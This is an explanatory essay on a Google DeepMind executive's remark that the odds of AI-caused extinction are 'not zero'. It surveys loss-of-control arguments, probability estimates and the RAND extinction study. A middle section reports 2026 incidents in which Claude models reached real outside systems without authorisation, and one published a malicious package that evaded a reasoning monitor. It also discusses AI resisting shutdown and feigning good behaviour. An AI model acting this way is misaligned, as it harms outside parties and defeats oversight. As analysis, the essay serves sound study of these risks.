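# Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind on the odds of human extinction from AI

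## What Lila Ibrahim said, and who she is

Lila Ibrahim is the chief AI readiness officer of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's artificial intelligence (AI) models. On 6 August 2026 the business magazine Fortune published an interview in which she said that the odds of AI wiping out the human race are "not zero", and that anything more exact would be a guess. Some other prominent people in the field are willing to give a percentage. Ibrahim has held senior posts at DeepMind since 2018, and by 2023 she was leading its operations and its work on responsibility and governance, so her refusal to give a percentage is not explained by a lack of access to the company's own evidence.

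### The interview

*Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) introduces the subject with a 2023 statement, which Ibrahim had signed, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. The article presents her answer as an estimate of how likely extinction is. "It's not zero," Ibrahim said. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." After an ellipsis in the printed text, she explains, "That's the engineer in me."

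Ibrahim told Fortune that her credence in human extinction from AI is above 0, but she did not give a specific figure. Credence is philosophers' term for a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 (certain that something will not happen) to 1 (certain that it will).

The article does not include the question Ibrahim was answering, and the word "extinction" does not appear in her quoted remarks. A little later she uses the phrase "existential risk", which specialists apply both to human extinction and to a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The natural reading is that Royle asked about extinction and Ibrahim answered that question, but the quotations would also fit a looser question, so they don't establish that she was making a precise claim about extinction.

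She was firmer about the duty to discuss the subject. She said it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", where "us" presumably means the people who build the technology. Two questions keep her up at night: whether everything possible is being done to reduce the risks, and whether everything possible is being done to make the most of the opportunity. She thinks the two go hand in hand. A person can ask both questions without knowing how big the danger is, which may be part of the appeal of framing the issue this way. But when the two aims conflict, such as when more testing would delay a useful product, someone has to judge how much the delay would reduce the danger.

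Ibrahim pointed to recent history as a reason to talk about risk. She saw the pandemic as a reminder that catastrophic risks are not always the ones people see coming. She also said that during the rise of the internet and then social media, businesses had talked too little about what could go wrong, and that "we" had made investment decisions without properly discussing the risks. That "we" arguably includes Ibrahim herself, who worked at the chipmaker Intel while the internet spread and joined a venture capital firm in 2010.

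The pandemic comparison fits AI extinction only loosely, because people have been describing this danger for years. Royle notes that the physicist Stephen Hawking warned of it nearly a decade before ChatGPT. The comparison does support watching for dangers that nobody has described yet, which are the hardest to assign a probability to. The internet and social media are a closer parallel, because there too the people who needed to raise awkward questions had money at stake.

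Ibrahim has also drawn a more reassuring lesson from the same years. In a Masters of Scale podcast interview, *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*, given while she was still chief operating officer, she remembered people asking whether computers would displace farmers and teachers. She said computers instead changed how people worked and opened up opportunities they had not imagined. The two lessons are compatible, since one concerns exaggerated fears about jobs and the other concerns harms that nobody discussed in time. Still, the history of the internet can be used to reassure people or to alarm them, and it gives little help in judging how large a new risk is.

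Ibrahim also suggested treating apocalyptic science fiction films as cautionary tales. She said that if nobody acts to reduce the danger or to invest in the good things, "we're ending up exactly where we don't want to go". On that view, the outcome depends on what people do next. A single figure for the odds obscures this, because the odds may be quite different if companies take more care than if they carry on as they are.

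The rest of the interview turned to AI's possible benefits, which Ibrahim was as reluctant to forecast as the risk of extinction. When Royle raised the predictions of several technology executives, including Elon Musk's that money will not matter by 2036, Ibrahim replied that she did not think anyone could really predict what a future state looks like. She preferred to talk about concrete uses, such as finding patterns that might help cure diseases and dealing with extreme weather and industrial waste, and about ways to keep the benefits from flowing only to the few people who run AI companies. She said she thinks more about "how we get to a future" than about what that future will look like.

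### From chip design to AI readiness

Fortune's headline mistakenly calls Ibrahim DeepMind's "chief AI officer", though the article gives her title correctly. At an AI company, a chief AI officer would presumably be in charge of building the models, and Ibrahim has never had that job.

She grew up in Indiana, the daughter of a Lebanese father and a Palestinian mother, and trained as an electrical engineer at Purdue University there. Her father designed microchips for heart pacemakers. At Intel she helped to design the Pentium microprocessor, and in the 1990s she moved to Japan to work on DVD and USB, which were then obscure. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*, writes that she left Intel in 2010 as a chief of staff "in charge of 85,000 people". Stackforce's *Lila Ibrahim*, an online profile that looks like a machine-made copy of her own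 CV, gives a slightly different history. It lists her as chief of staff to Intel's Craig Barrett from 2004 to 2007, and then as head of the company's emerging markets group for three years. The profile is probably right, because DeepMind also mentioned the emerging markets job when it announced her appointment in 2018.

She went from Intel to the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, where she worked with the investor John Doerr. She told Masters of Scale that she missed building things, and she moved to Coursera, an online education company the firm had invested in. It had about 40 people when she arrived, and she became its chief operating officer. She planned to take a year off after Coursera, but Doerr, who sat on the board of Google's parent company Alphabet, asked her to meet one more entrepreneur. After more than 50 hours of interviews, she became DeepMind's first chief operating officer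 in April 2018.

This history partly explains the phrase "the engineer in me". A chip designer can run a part until it fails, count the failures and quote a rate. Nobody can test human extinction that way, and an engineer with those habits might well feel that a percentage without a test behind it is a kind of pretence. The Royal Academy of Engineering elected her a Fellow in 2026, which supports her description of herself as an engineer. But she has spent most of her working life since Intel running organisations, and she has said that she had no background in machine learning when DeepMind approached her. Her answer carries weight as the judgement of a well-placed insider, but it does not rest on her own research into how likely extinction is.

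She moved to her present post in January 2026, according to Stackforce, and is the first person to hold it. Team4Tech's *Lila Ibrahim*, a biography on the site of an education non-profit she co-founded, gives her remit as "helping prepare the world for more powerful & capable AI", with teams that work across industry, education, government and civil society. Stackforce lists four groups under her: Frontier AI Global Affairs, the Strategic Initiatives & Public Engagement Lab, the Impact Accelerator and the Responsibility team. One example of the work is *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026), a February post that introduced the company's partnership with India, part of a programme of agreements with national governments.

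The word "readiness" implies that something is coming. At Google DeepMind, that is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023) called AGI a "nebulous concept" and the company's ultimate mission. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and usually means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all these tasks. Helping schools and governments get ready for such systems is a different job from deciding whether to build them. When she was chief operating officer, Ibrahim told Masters of Scale that she oversaw all of the company's responsibility and frontier safety work. Frontier safety deals with severe dangers from the most advanced models. The list of teams on Stackforce includes responsibility but not frontier safety. The list may be incomplete, but her title alone doesn't show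 that she has the final say over whether the company releases a dangerous model.

### What she had said before

Ibrahim once indirectly said more about the risk than that it was "not zero". In a 2023 profile for TIME, Henshall reported that she would not have joined DeepMind unless she felt AI's opportunities outweighed its risks. The severity of those risks had struck her during her interviews there in 2017. "I have twin daughters," she told Henshall, and she had kept wondering whether she could tuck them in at night.

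A person who says that the good outweighs the bad needs some idea of how likely the bad is. Probabilities of extinction of 0.0001 and 0.5 are both above zero, but very few parents would accept 0.5 for the sake of better medicine. So either Ibrahim had a rough upper limit in mind when she took the job, or she meant something narrower than a comparison of all the good with all the bad. The narrower reading is quite possible. She may have been thinking mainly of lesser harms. She may also have reasoned that DeepMind would go on building AI with or without her, and that she could help it go better. She has described taking the job as something like "a moral calling", and the questions she recalled for Henshall were whether she was the right person and whether this was the right place. In that case she was weighing her own contribution, which she could do without any view on the overall odds.

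In the remarks Fortune printed in 2026, she still mentioned risk and opportunity together but no longer said which was larger. That is little reason to think she has become more worried. The two interviewers were looking for different things, and a person explaining why she took a job will naturally talk about what decided it.

The risks she mentions have also varied. In June 2023, shortly after she signed the extinction statement, she wrote to TNW that people should take "new and emerging risks" extremely seriously, giving bias, safety and inequality as examples. The headline of CNN's *‘My job is to worry’* (2024), taken from her words, was about worry in general. She described a continuum to Masters of Scale, with bias and misinformation at the near end, then misuse by people with bad intentions, and at the far end the questions of "who's in control" and whose values the technology is aligned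 to.

Most talk of extinction belongs at the far end. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Ibrahim mentioned both in a single sentence of the podcast before moving on. Her three-word answer to Fortune is plainer than anything in these earlier interviews.

She also gave Henshall an example of caution: DeepMind had technology similar to ChatGPT before ChatGPT came out, but decided not to release it because it tended to get facts wrong. This is some evidence of caution, since the company gave up a chance to be first. It is weaker evidence of how DeepMind would behave with a rival already ahead of it, which was roughly Google's position in the summer of 2026.

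### The change at the top of Google DeepMind

On 5 August 2026, the day before the interview appeared, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, which he co-founded. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he would become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He also remains chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. He reports to Sundar Pichai, who heads Google and Alphabet. According to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. Hassabis works in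 London and Kavukcuoglu in California, and three anonymous DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that they saw the move as a broader change of structure.

Google was under pressure at the time. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind a June target. Nolan wrote that Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure the same day. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quoted memos in which Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work" and Kavukcuoglu wrote of operating with "absolute intention and velocity". Kavukcuoglu added that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed.

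Royle's interview does not mention any of this or say when she and Ibrahim spoke. They may have talked before the announcement, so it would be wrong to read "not zero" as a comment on the new leadership or a final criticism of the old. Ibrahim stayed at the company, and in the later article Royle described her as one of its most senior remaining executives.

The reshuffle matters more because of Ibrahim's job. Hassabis wrote to staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand". In May he had told Axios that it could arrive in four years or even sooner (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026), and had warned at Google's developer conference that society had only a few years left to prepare. On his timetable, Ibrahim and her teams have until about 2030.

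## What counts as extinction, and how AI could cause it

People who talk about AI wiping out humanity often have different events in mind. In the strict sense, extinction means the death of every human. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that includes any permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Disempowerment means humanity survives but permanently loses control over its future. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control without people's consent. A takeover could end in disempowerment or extinction, or in neither if people later regained control.

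### Three test cases

If 99% of the world's roughly 8 billion people died, about 80 million would be left, roughly the population of Germany. This would be the worst disaster in history, but not extinction. Whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors could do next. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a disaster catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. They consider a collapse with no recovery at all extremely unlikely.

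If AI rules and people can never get control back, but everyone lives, this is disempowerment. Writers disagree about whether it is also an existential catastrophe. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, count a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, but not one in which AI holds political power and allows people a good deal of private freedom. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is stricter. He gives a 95% probability that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which leaves a small chance that AI rulers would make a good future. He objects to people having such rule forced on them, but thinks that sharing power with AI might eventually be right if people chose it knowing what they were doing.

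In a third case, births stop everywhere and permanently, but nobody is killed. The last people would die of old age about 120 years later. This would still be extinction, but a forecast with a deadline could miss it. If births stopped in 2050, a prediction of extinction by 2100 would be wrong, even though nothing could prevent extinction by then. The existential catastrophe would have happened long before the last death, when it became impossible to restart births.

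Fortune's comparison treats several of these outcomes as if they were the same. After Ibrahim's answer, Royle cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who put the odds of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, and then Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who gave a figure of 25%. But Amodei's 25% is for the future going "really, really badly", which could also describe a lasting dictatorship or a war that killed a billion people, so his higher figure doesn't show that he is more worried about extinction than Hinton is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes an earlier remark in which Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Amodei doesn't say in the quotation Royle uses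 what share of these bad futures would end in extinction. If he thought it was one in five, his 25% would imply a 5% chance of extinction, half of Hinton's lower figure.

P(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster, is ambiguous in the same way. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but in the same sentence describes both routes to doom as leading to extinction.

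"Catastrophic" can mean something much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophic harms, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and a single hurricane has cost more than $100 billion. The probability of harms on that scale is therefore no guide to the probability of human extinction.

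### The argument from loss of control

The best-known argument that AI could cause extinction begins with people losing control of it. It has four premises:

1. People build AI far more capable than today's.
2. Some of that AI is misaligned.
3. The misaligned AI can overcome human resistance.
4. Everyone dies, rather than merely losing power.

These share the idea that power is useful for almost any purpose. A system that plans ahead would usually do better at its task, whatever the task was, if it had more money and computers and nobody could switch it off. It could come into conflict with people without hating them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread and doesn't adapt when people try to contain it.

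Carlsmith concludes that AI could permanently disempower humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe. His conclusion does not depend on everyone dying. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise treats misalignment, power-seeking, disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Anyone who uses this work to argue that AI could cause extinction also has to show that disempowerment could lead to extinction.

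Sceptics doubt that AI capability is a single quantity that can keep growing. Intelligence includes learning, reasoning, creativity and other abilities, and progress in each may not add up to general superiority over people. Returns may also diminish as the easy improvements run out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more doubtful of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The sample is small and probably tilted towards people who take the subject seriously, since most of the 182 researchers invited did not take part.

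The argument can hold despite much of this scepticism, because it does not require a single scale of intelligence. Carlsmith's version requires only systems that can plan, understand how power works, and beat the best people at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that even AI at roughly the human level could threaten humanity. Governments could ban the work, but the whole world would have to agree, and each country would have something to gain from carrying on. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that models were already "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". He has an interest in saying so, but this premise is still the easiest of the four to accept.

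**Misalignment.** Developers reward helpful behaviour and penalise harmful behaviour across a huge range of situations, and the models people use every day behave well most of the time. A system with ordinary, limited aims would also have little reason to take over the world. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counter that nobody writes a model's aims into it by hand. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the behaviour looks right, and engineers cannot yet read those numbers well enough to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. Models still cheat at tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts.

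Lying about a programming task is very different from planning to seize power, so those examples are limited evidence. It is harder to answer Carlsmith's point that a system with its own long-term aims might behave well for years, because misbehaving early would get it caught and corrected. If a system is clever enough to wait, observers therefore can't tell from its good behaviour today whether it has such aims.

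**Human resistance.** Carlsmith himself provides much of the case against this premise. If AI tried and failed to grab money or infrastructure, people would be frightened, and governments and companies could respond with recalls, new laws or bans. Societies have held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, after several accidents, some uses of nuclear power. AI systems would also usually need laboratories, materials and time to make new weapons and machines. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the best-known accounts of why AI might not let people switch it off, and asks whether they support fears of catastrophe. It concludes that a clearer view of the problem may create difficulties for the traditional arguments.

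Those who accept the premise reply that people may not get a useful warning. If AI speeds up its own development, there may be little time between the first alarming failure and systems too strong to stop. A developer that delays to be careful also risks falling behind its competitors. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that oversight of very powerful AI would have to be extraordinarily reliable, especially over the few thousand years they consider. For example, a hypothetical safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. This argument is strong for the very long run but weaker for Hinton's three decades, over which the same safeguard would have about a 97% chance of lasting.

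An AI system that had taken power from humanity would not obviously need to kill people. They might be useful as workers, or easy to leave alone. Carlsmith notes that such a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling valuable services, and that training might remove any tendency to harm people directly while leaving other faults in place. Scher and colleagues give two reasons people might still die. The AI might kill them to stop them from building a rival AI, or it might pursue a project that killed them as a side effect because it took no account of human survival.

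Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that once people had permanently lost control, an AI would have billions of years to carry out whatever plan it had. This answers the objection that killing everyone is technically difficult, but it does little to show that an AI would try. A slow extinction would again fall outside most forecasters' deadlines. The premise that distinguishes extinction from the other outcomes people call doom is therefore still the least well supported of the four.

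### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 three organisations disclosed cases that are relevant to misalignment. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. The company later found a fourth. All four Claude incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, without the safeguards that protect the released models. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

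At first Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures, but it later judged them more harshly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When investigators reran the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly went ahead and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was biased towards reading the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and that it was reckless about harm. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

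The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 had internet access this time because the institute deliberately provided it, not because of a configuration mistake. The model, again running without the usual safeguards, took a series of unauthorised actions online.

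These cases are good evidence that training can produce a capable model that does harm its makers did not intend and may not foresee. They are weaker evidence for the kind of misalignment that the extinction argument depends on. The Claude models were trying much too hard to finish exercises that people had set them. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that agents coordinated with each other, had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight.

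In Anthropic's recreation of one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two successors still did so about 30% of the time. The successors did so only after stating that they were in a simulation. They were correct, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real setting.

The incidents provide very little evidence about whether AI could overcome human resistance, because breaking into a company that is not expecting an attack is quite different from defeating governments that know they are in a fight. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. This should worry anyone who plans to rely on AI to monitor AI, but it is one failed safeguard among several. The 2026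 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The incidents provide no evidence about whether everyone would die after a takeover, since there was no takeover and the investigators found no model with a goal of killing people.

### Multiplying the premises

Someone who is unsure of the premises can still give each one a probability. If each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, the probability that all four are true is the product of the four numbers. For illustration, the probabilities might be 0.8 that people build far more capable AI, 0.4 that some of it is then dangerously misaligned, 0.3 that it can then overcome resistance, and 0.2 that everyone then dies.

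0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0192, or about 1.9%

Without the last factor the answer is 9.6%, the probability of a successful takeover whether or not people survive it. On these figures, someone who reports a P(doom) of 10% and someone who reports a 2% chance of extinction may differ only in whether they count takeovers that people survive.

The result is also very sensitive to the factors chosen. Halving each one gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.1, or 0.12%, which is one sixteenth of the original result. Few people could say with confidence whether they would put the probability that AI would overcome human resistance at 0.3 or 0.15.

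Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave 65% to powerful planning systems becoming feasible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. He then gave 65% to some of the systems seeking power in damaging ways, 40% to this escalating until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The result was about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He described the numbers as unstable and asked readers to treat them as very tentative.

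The forecaster Eli Lifland worked through the same six premises in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and got 30%. He agreed with Carlsmith on the first and last premises, and none of his other figures was more than double Carlsmith's, but his total was about six times as high.

Lifland also thought that the form of the argument lowers estimates, because a chain of premises leads readers to ask whether some particular AI system will defeat humanity. He preferred to ask how people could reach a state in which no developer anywhere releases a system that defeats humanity, which may be very hard to achieve. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters, but thought that estimating the odds of a broadly good future would raise too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse AI that worked as intended.

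Lifland's complaint is related to what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman discusses three errors behind it, using a forecast that split Donald Trump's path to victory into stages. People forget that other routes may lead to the same result. They tend to choose middling probabilities, and multiplying several of these together always gives a small number. They also fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had come true.

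A small example shows how much failing to update can matter. Suppose we are equally likely to be in an easy world or a hard one. In the easy world, dangerous misalignment has a probability of 0.1, and so does AI overcoming resistance. In the hard world, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5. The averages are 0.4 and 0.3, as in the illustration above, and their product is 0.12. But the true probability of both happening is the average of 0.01 and 0.35, which is 0.18. This is higher because misalignment would be evidence for the hard world, so if it happened, the chance of AI overcoming resistance should rise from 0.3 to 0.45. With that correction, the extinction estimate rises from 1.9% to 2.9%.

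Other routes can be added in. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes an AI takeover by a system whose aims are good but which nobody can correct:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned, and p₄ that a well-aligned system resists correction. With values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, misaligned AI contributes 9.6% and well-aligned AI that resists correction contributes 1.4%, for a total of 11%. Doom in this formula includes disempowerment, so the total is not a probability of extinction.

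*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite mistake, in which a long list of routes to an outcome can make it look more likely than it is if each route is assigned a slightly too high probability. Ten independent routes at 2% each give a total of about 18%. If the evidence really supported 0.2% for each, the total would be about 2%. People seldom do this calculation. More often they just say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, and the exaggeration goes unnoticed.

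The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive AI. Scientific progress might stall, governments might ban AI research, the AI might have harmless goals, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough. They argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these safeguards to rule out a significant risk. Whether that is true depends on how large a risk counts as significant. If each safeguard had a 68% chance of working after the ones before it had failed, the chance of all four failing would be about 1%. A confidence of 68% is not extreme, although it is high for the last safeguard once the other three have failed.

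In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defended long chains of premises by arguing that refusing to split a claim up can hide how many things must all be true. He also restated the argument with fewer premises as a check, which seems the sensible way to use the method. The probability reached by multiplying the estimates together deserves little trust, but the individual estimates show where two people disagree. Most of the gap between Carlsmith's and Lifland's results comes from their views on how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain unsafe ones.

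### Misuse, war and the RAND study

AI could also contribute to mass death while doing exactly what someone told it to do. A terrorist, for example, could misuse it to help make a biological weapon. Such misuse doesn't require misalignment, and in such cases an AI that obeys every instruction would be more dangerous than one that sometimes refuses. War could cause a catastrophe even if neither side wants one. Scher and colleagues warn that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and give governments a reason to strike first. They nonetheless think humanity would probably survive misuse and war, and they most fear AI that permanently takes power.

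In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could physically cause human extinction by any such means. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical of the danger. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an attempt to kill everyone could succeed, not whether AI would make one, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

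The team judged nuclear weapons the least likely of the three means of extinction it studied. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. Even if AI fired them all, the team thought some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. People are too widely scattered to target directly, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

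**Pathogens** were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But they judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening.

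**Geoengineering**, or deliberately changing the climate, was also plausible. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles, but industry can make much stronger greenhouse gases, some of which last for centuries. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if AI could arrange their production without being stopped.

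The team could not rule out extinction, but it concluded that AI would need four things at once to cause it: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to get people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

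RAND and the more pessimistic writers disagree mainly about that last judgement. Scher and colleagues think people could die as a side effect of an AI pursuing something else, so the AI would not need extinction as an objective. RAND's conclusion is persuasive for an AI working with roughly today's factories and weapons, since reaching every isolated village would take deliberate effort. It is less persuasive for an AI that has already taken over and spent decades building its own industry. Existential Risk Observatory similarly objects that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it.

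RAND's list is more reassuring about misuse. A human attacker could supply the objective and might recruit helpers without any AI. But the attacker and the helpers are mortal too, so someone or something would have to kill the survivors after the attacker and helpers had died or lost contact with one another. If an AI could do that unaided, nobody would be able to stop it, and the danger would again be loss of control.

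## What "not zero" says and what it leaves open

Taken literally, Ibrahim's "It's not zero" rules out only a probability of zero. Someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a trillion could say it truthfully, and so could someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain. If three people gave her answer, one might put the probability at 1 in 10 million, another at 1 in 1,000 and the third at 1 in 10. The highest figure is a million times the lowest, but a listener couldn't tell from the answer alone which person held which view.

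The answer has no time frame either. A person could think extinction is very unlikely by 2036 but quite likely by 2200, and "not zero" would describe both estimates.

### Why theorists avoid zero

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice never to assign a probability of 0 to anything logically possible, or of 1 to anything that could logically fail to happen. He took the name from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Philosophers call a closely related requirement "regularity".

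The reason for the rule comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a credence when evidence arrives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, such as that AI will cause extinction, and E is new evidence. P(H) is the credence in H before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the credence afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if H is true, and P(E), which must be above 0, is the overall probability of seeing it. If P(H) is 0, the numerator is 0 however strongly the evidence favours H, so P(H | E) is also 0.

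Unlike a credence of 0, even a tiny starting credence can rise with evidence. Suppose researchers make three independent discoveries, each 1,000 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A person who began at 1 in 10 million would move to about 1 in 10,000 after the first discovery, 9% after the second and 99% after the third.

Regularity is hard to maintain when there are infinitely many possibilities. A perfectly random spinner can stop at any of infinitely many exact angles. If every angle had the same probability above 0, the probabilities of enough angles would add up to more than 1. Each angle must therefore have a probability of 0, yet the spinner will stop at one of them. Some philosophers respond by allowing infinitely small probabilities, while others give up regularity for such cases. This problem doesn't justify assigning 0 to human extinction, which, unlike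 stopping at a single exact angle, could happen in many ways.

Cromwell's rule sets no minimum above 0, though. The From the New World essay *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to giving an unprecedented disaster at least a 1% or 5% chance just because smaller disasters have happened. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins, less than one in a trillion. The essay also argues that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

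The coin example shows that a sensible person can give a probability below 1%. But it is a poor model of AI risk because safeguards may not be independent of each other, as coin tosses are. If one mistaken assumption about training affected every safeguard, several could fail together. The historical argument is more relevant, but it is only about how capable AI will become.

A reader who replied to the essay raised what seems to me the right question for anyone who says "not zero", and it applies well to Ibrahim.

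The reader gave small probabilities to several disasters, and wondered whether these came from good arguments about each one or only from a reluctance to say zero about anything. If Ibrahim was just following Cromwell's rule, her answer would apply equally to any possible cause of extinction, however far-fetched. But she also told Fortune that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk, which suggests she takes the risk from AI more seriously than the rule alone requires.

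### Who says zero

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen does appear to disagree with her. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* reports that he puts the probability at 0%, and calls this a logical impossibility because nobody can rule out something that has never happened under conditions nobody has tested. That claim is too strong, since the laws of probability allow a credence of 0 in an event without precedent. A better objection is that no evidence that the event is coming could raise a credence of 0.

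Andreessen argues in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error, since AI is mathematics and code and doesn't want anything. If he is right, 0 is a natural figure, because no discovery could make a category error more probable. But he could be mistaken about which category AI belongs in, and a small chance of that is enough to bring the probability above 0. His argument also covers only an AI that decides to kill, so it doesn't rule out people dying as a side effect of some other project, or a person using AI to kill them.

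He may also have been rounding. Any probability below half a percent is 0% to the nearest whole number, so the speaker who puts the odds at 1 in 1,000 could say "zero percent" to one interviewer and "not zero" to another without changing their mind.

Ibrahim's view is compatible with that of Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs and is often named as the leading sceptic. Axios quotes him as saying that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and reports that he considers any guess a wild one. Something can be much less likely than nuclear war and still have a probability above 0. If the chance of nuclear war were 5%, LeCun's remark would fit an estimate of 1 in 10 million and probably one of 1 in 1,000. He gives a rough upper limit, while Ibrahim gives only a lower one. They may well disagree about the risk, but these remarks don't show that they do.

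### A comparison with natural extinction

"Not zero" is also true of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes, and here there is a record to work from. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction in each year is r, the chance of lasting that long is:

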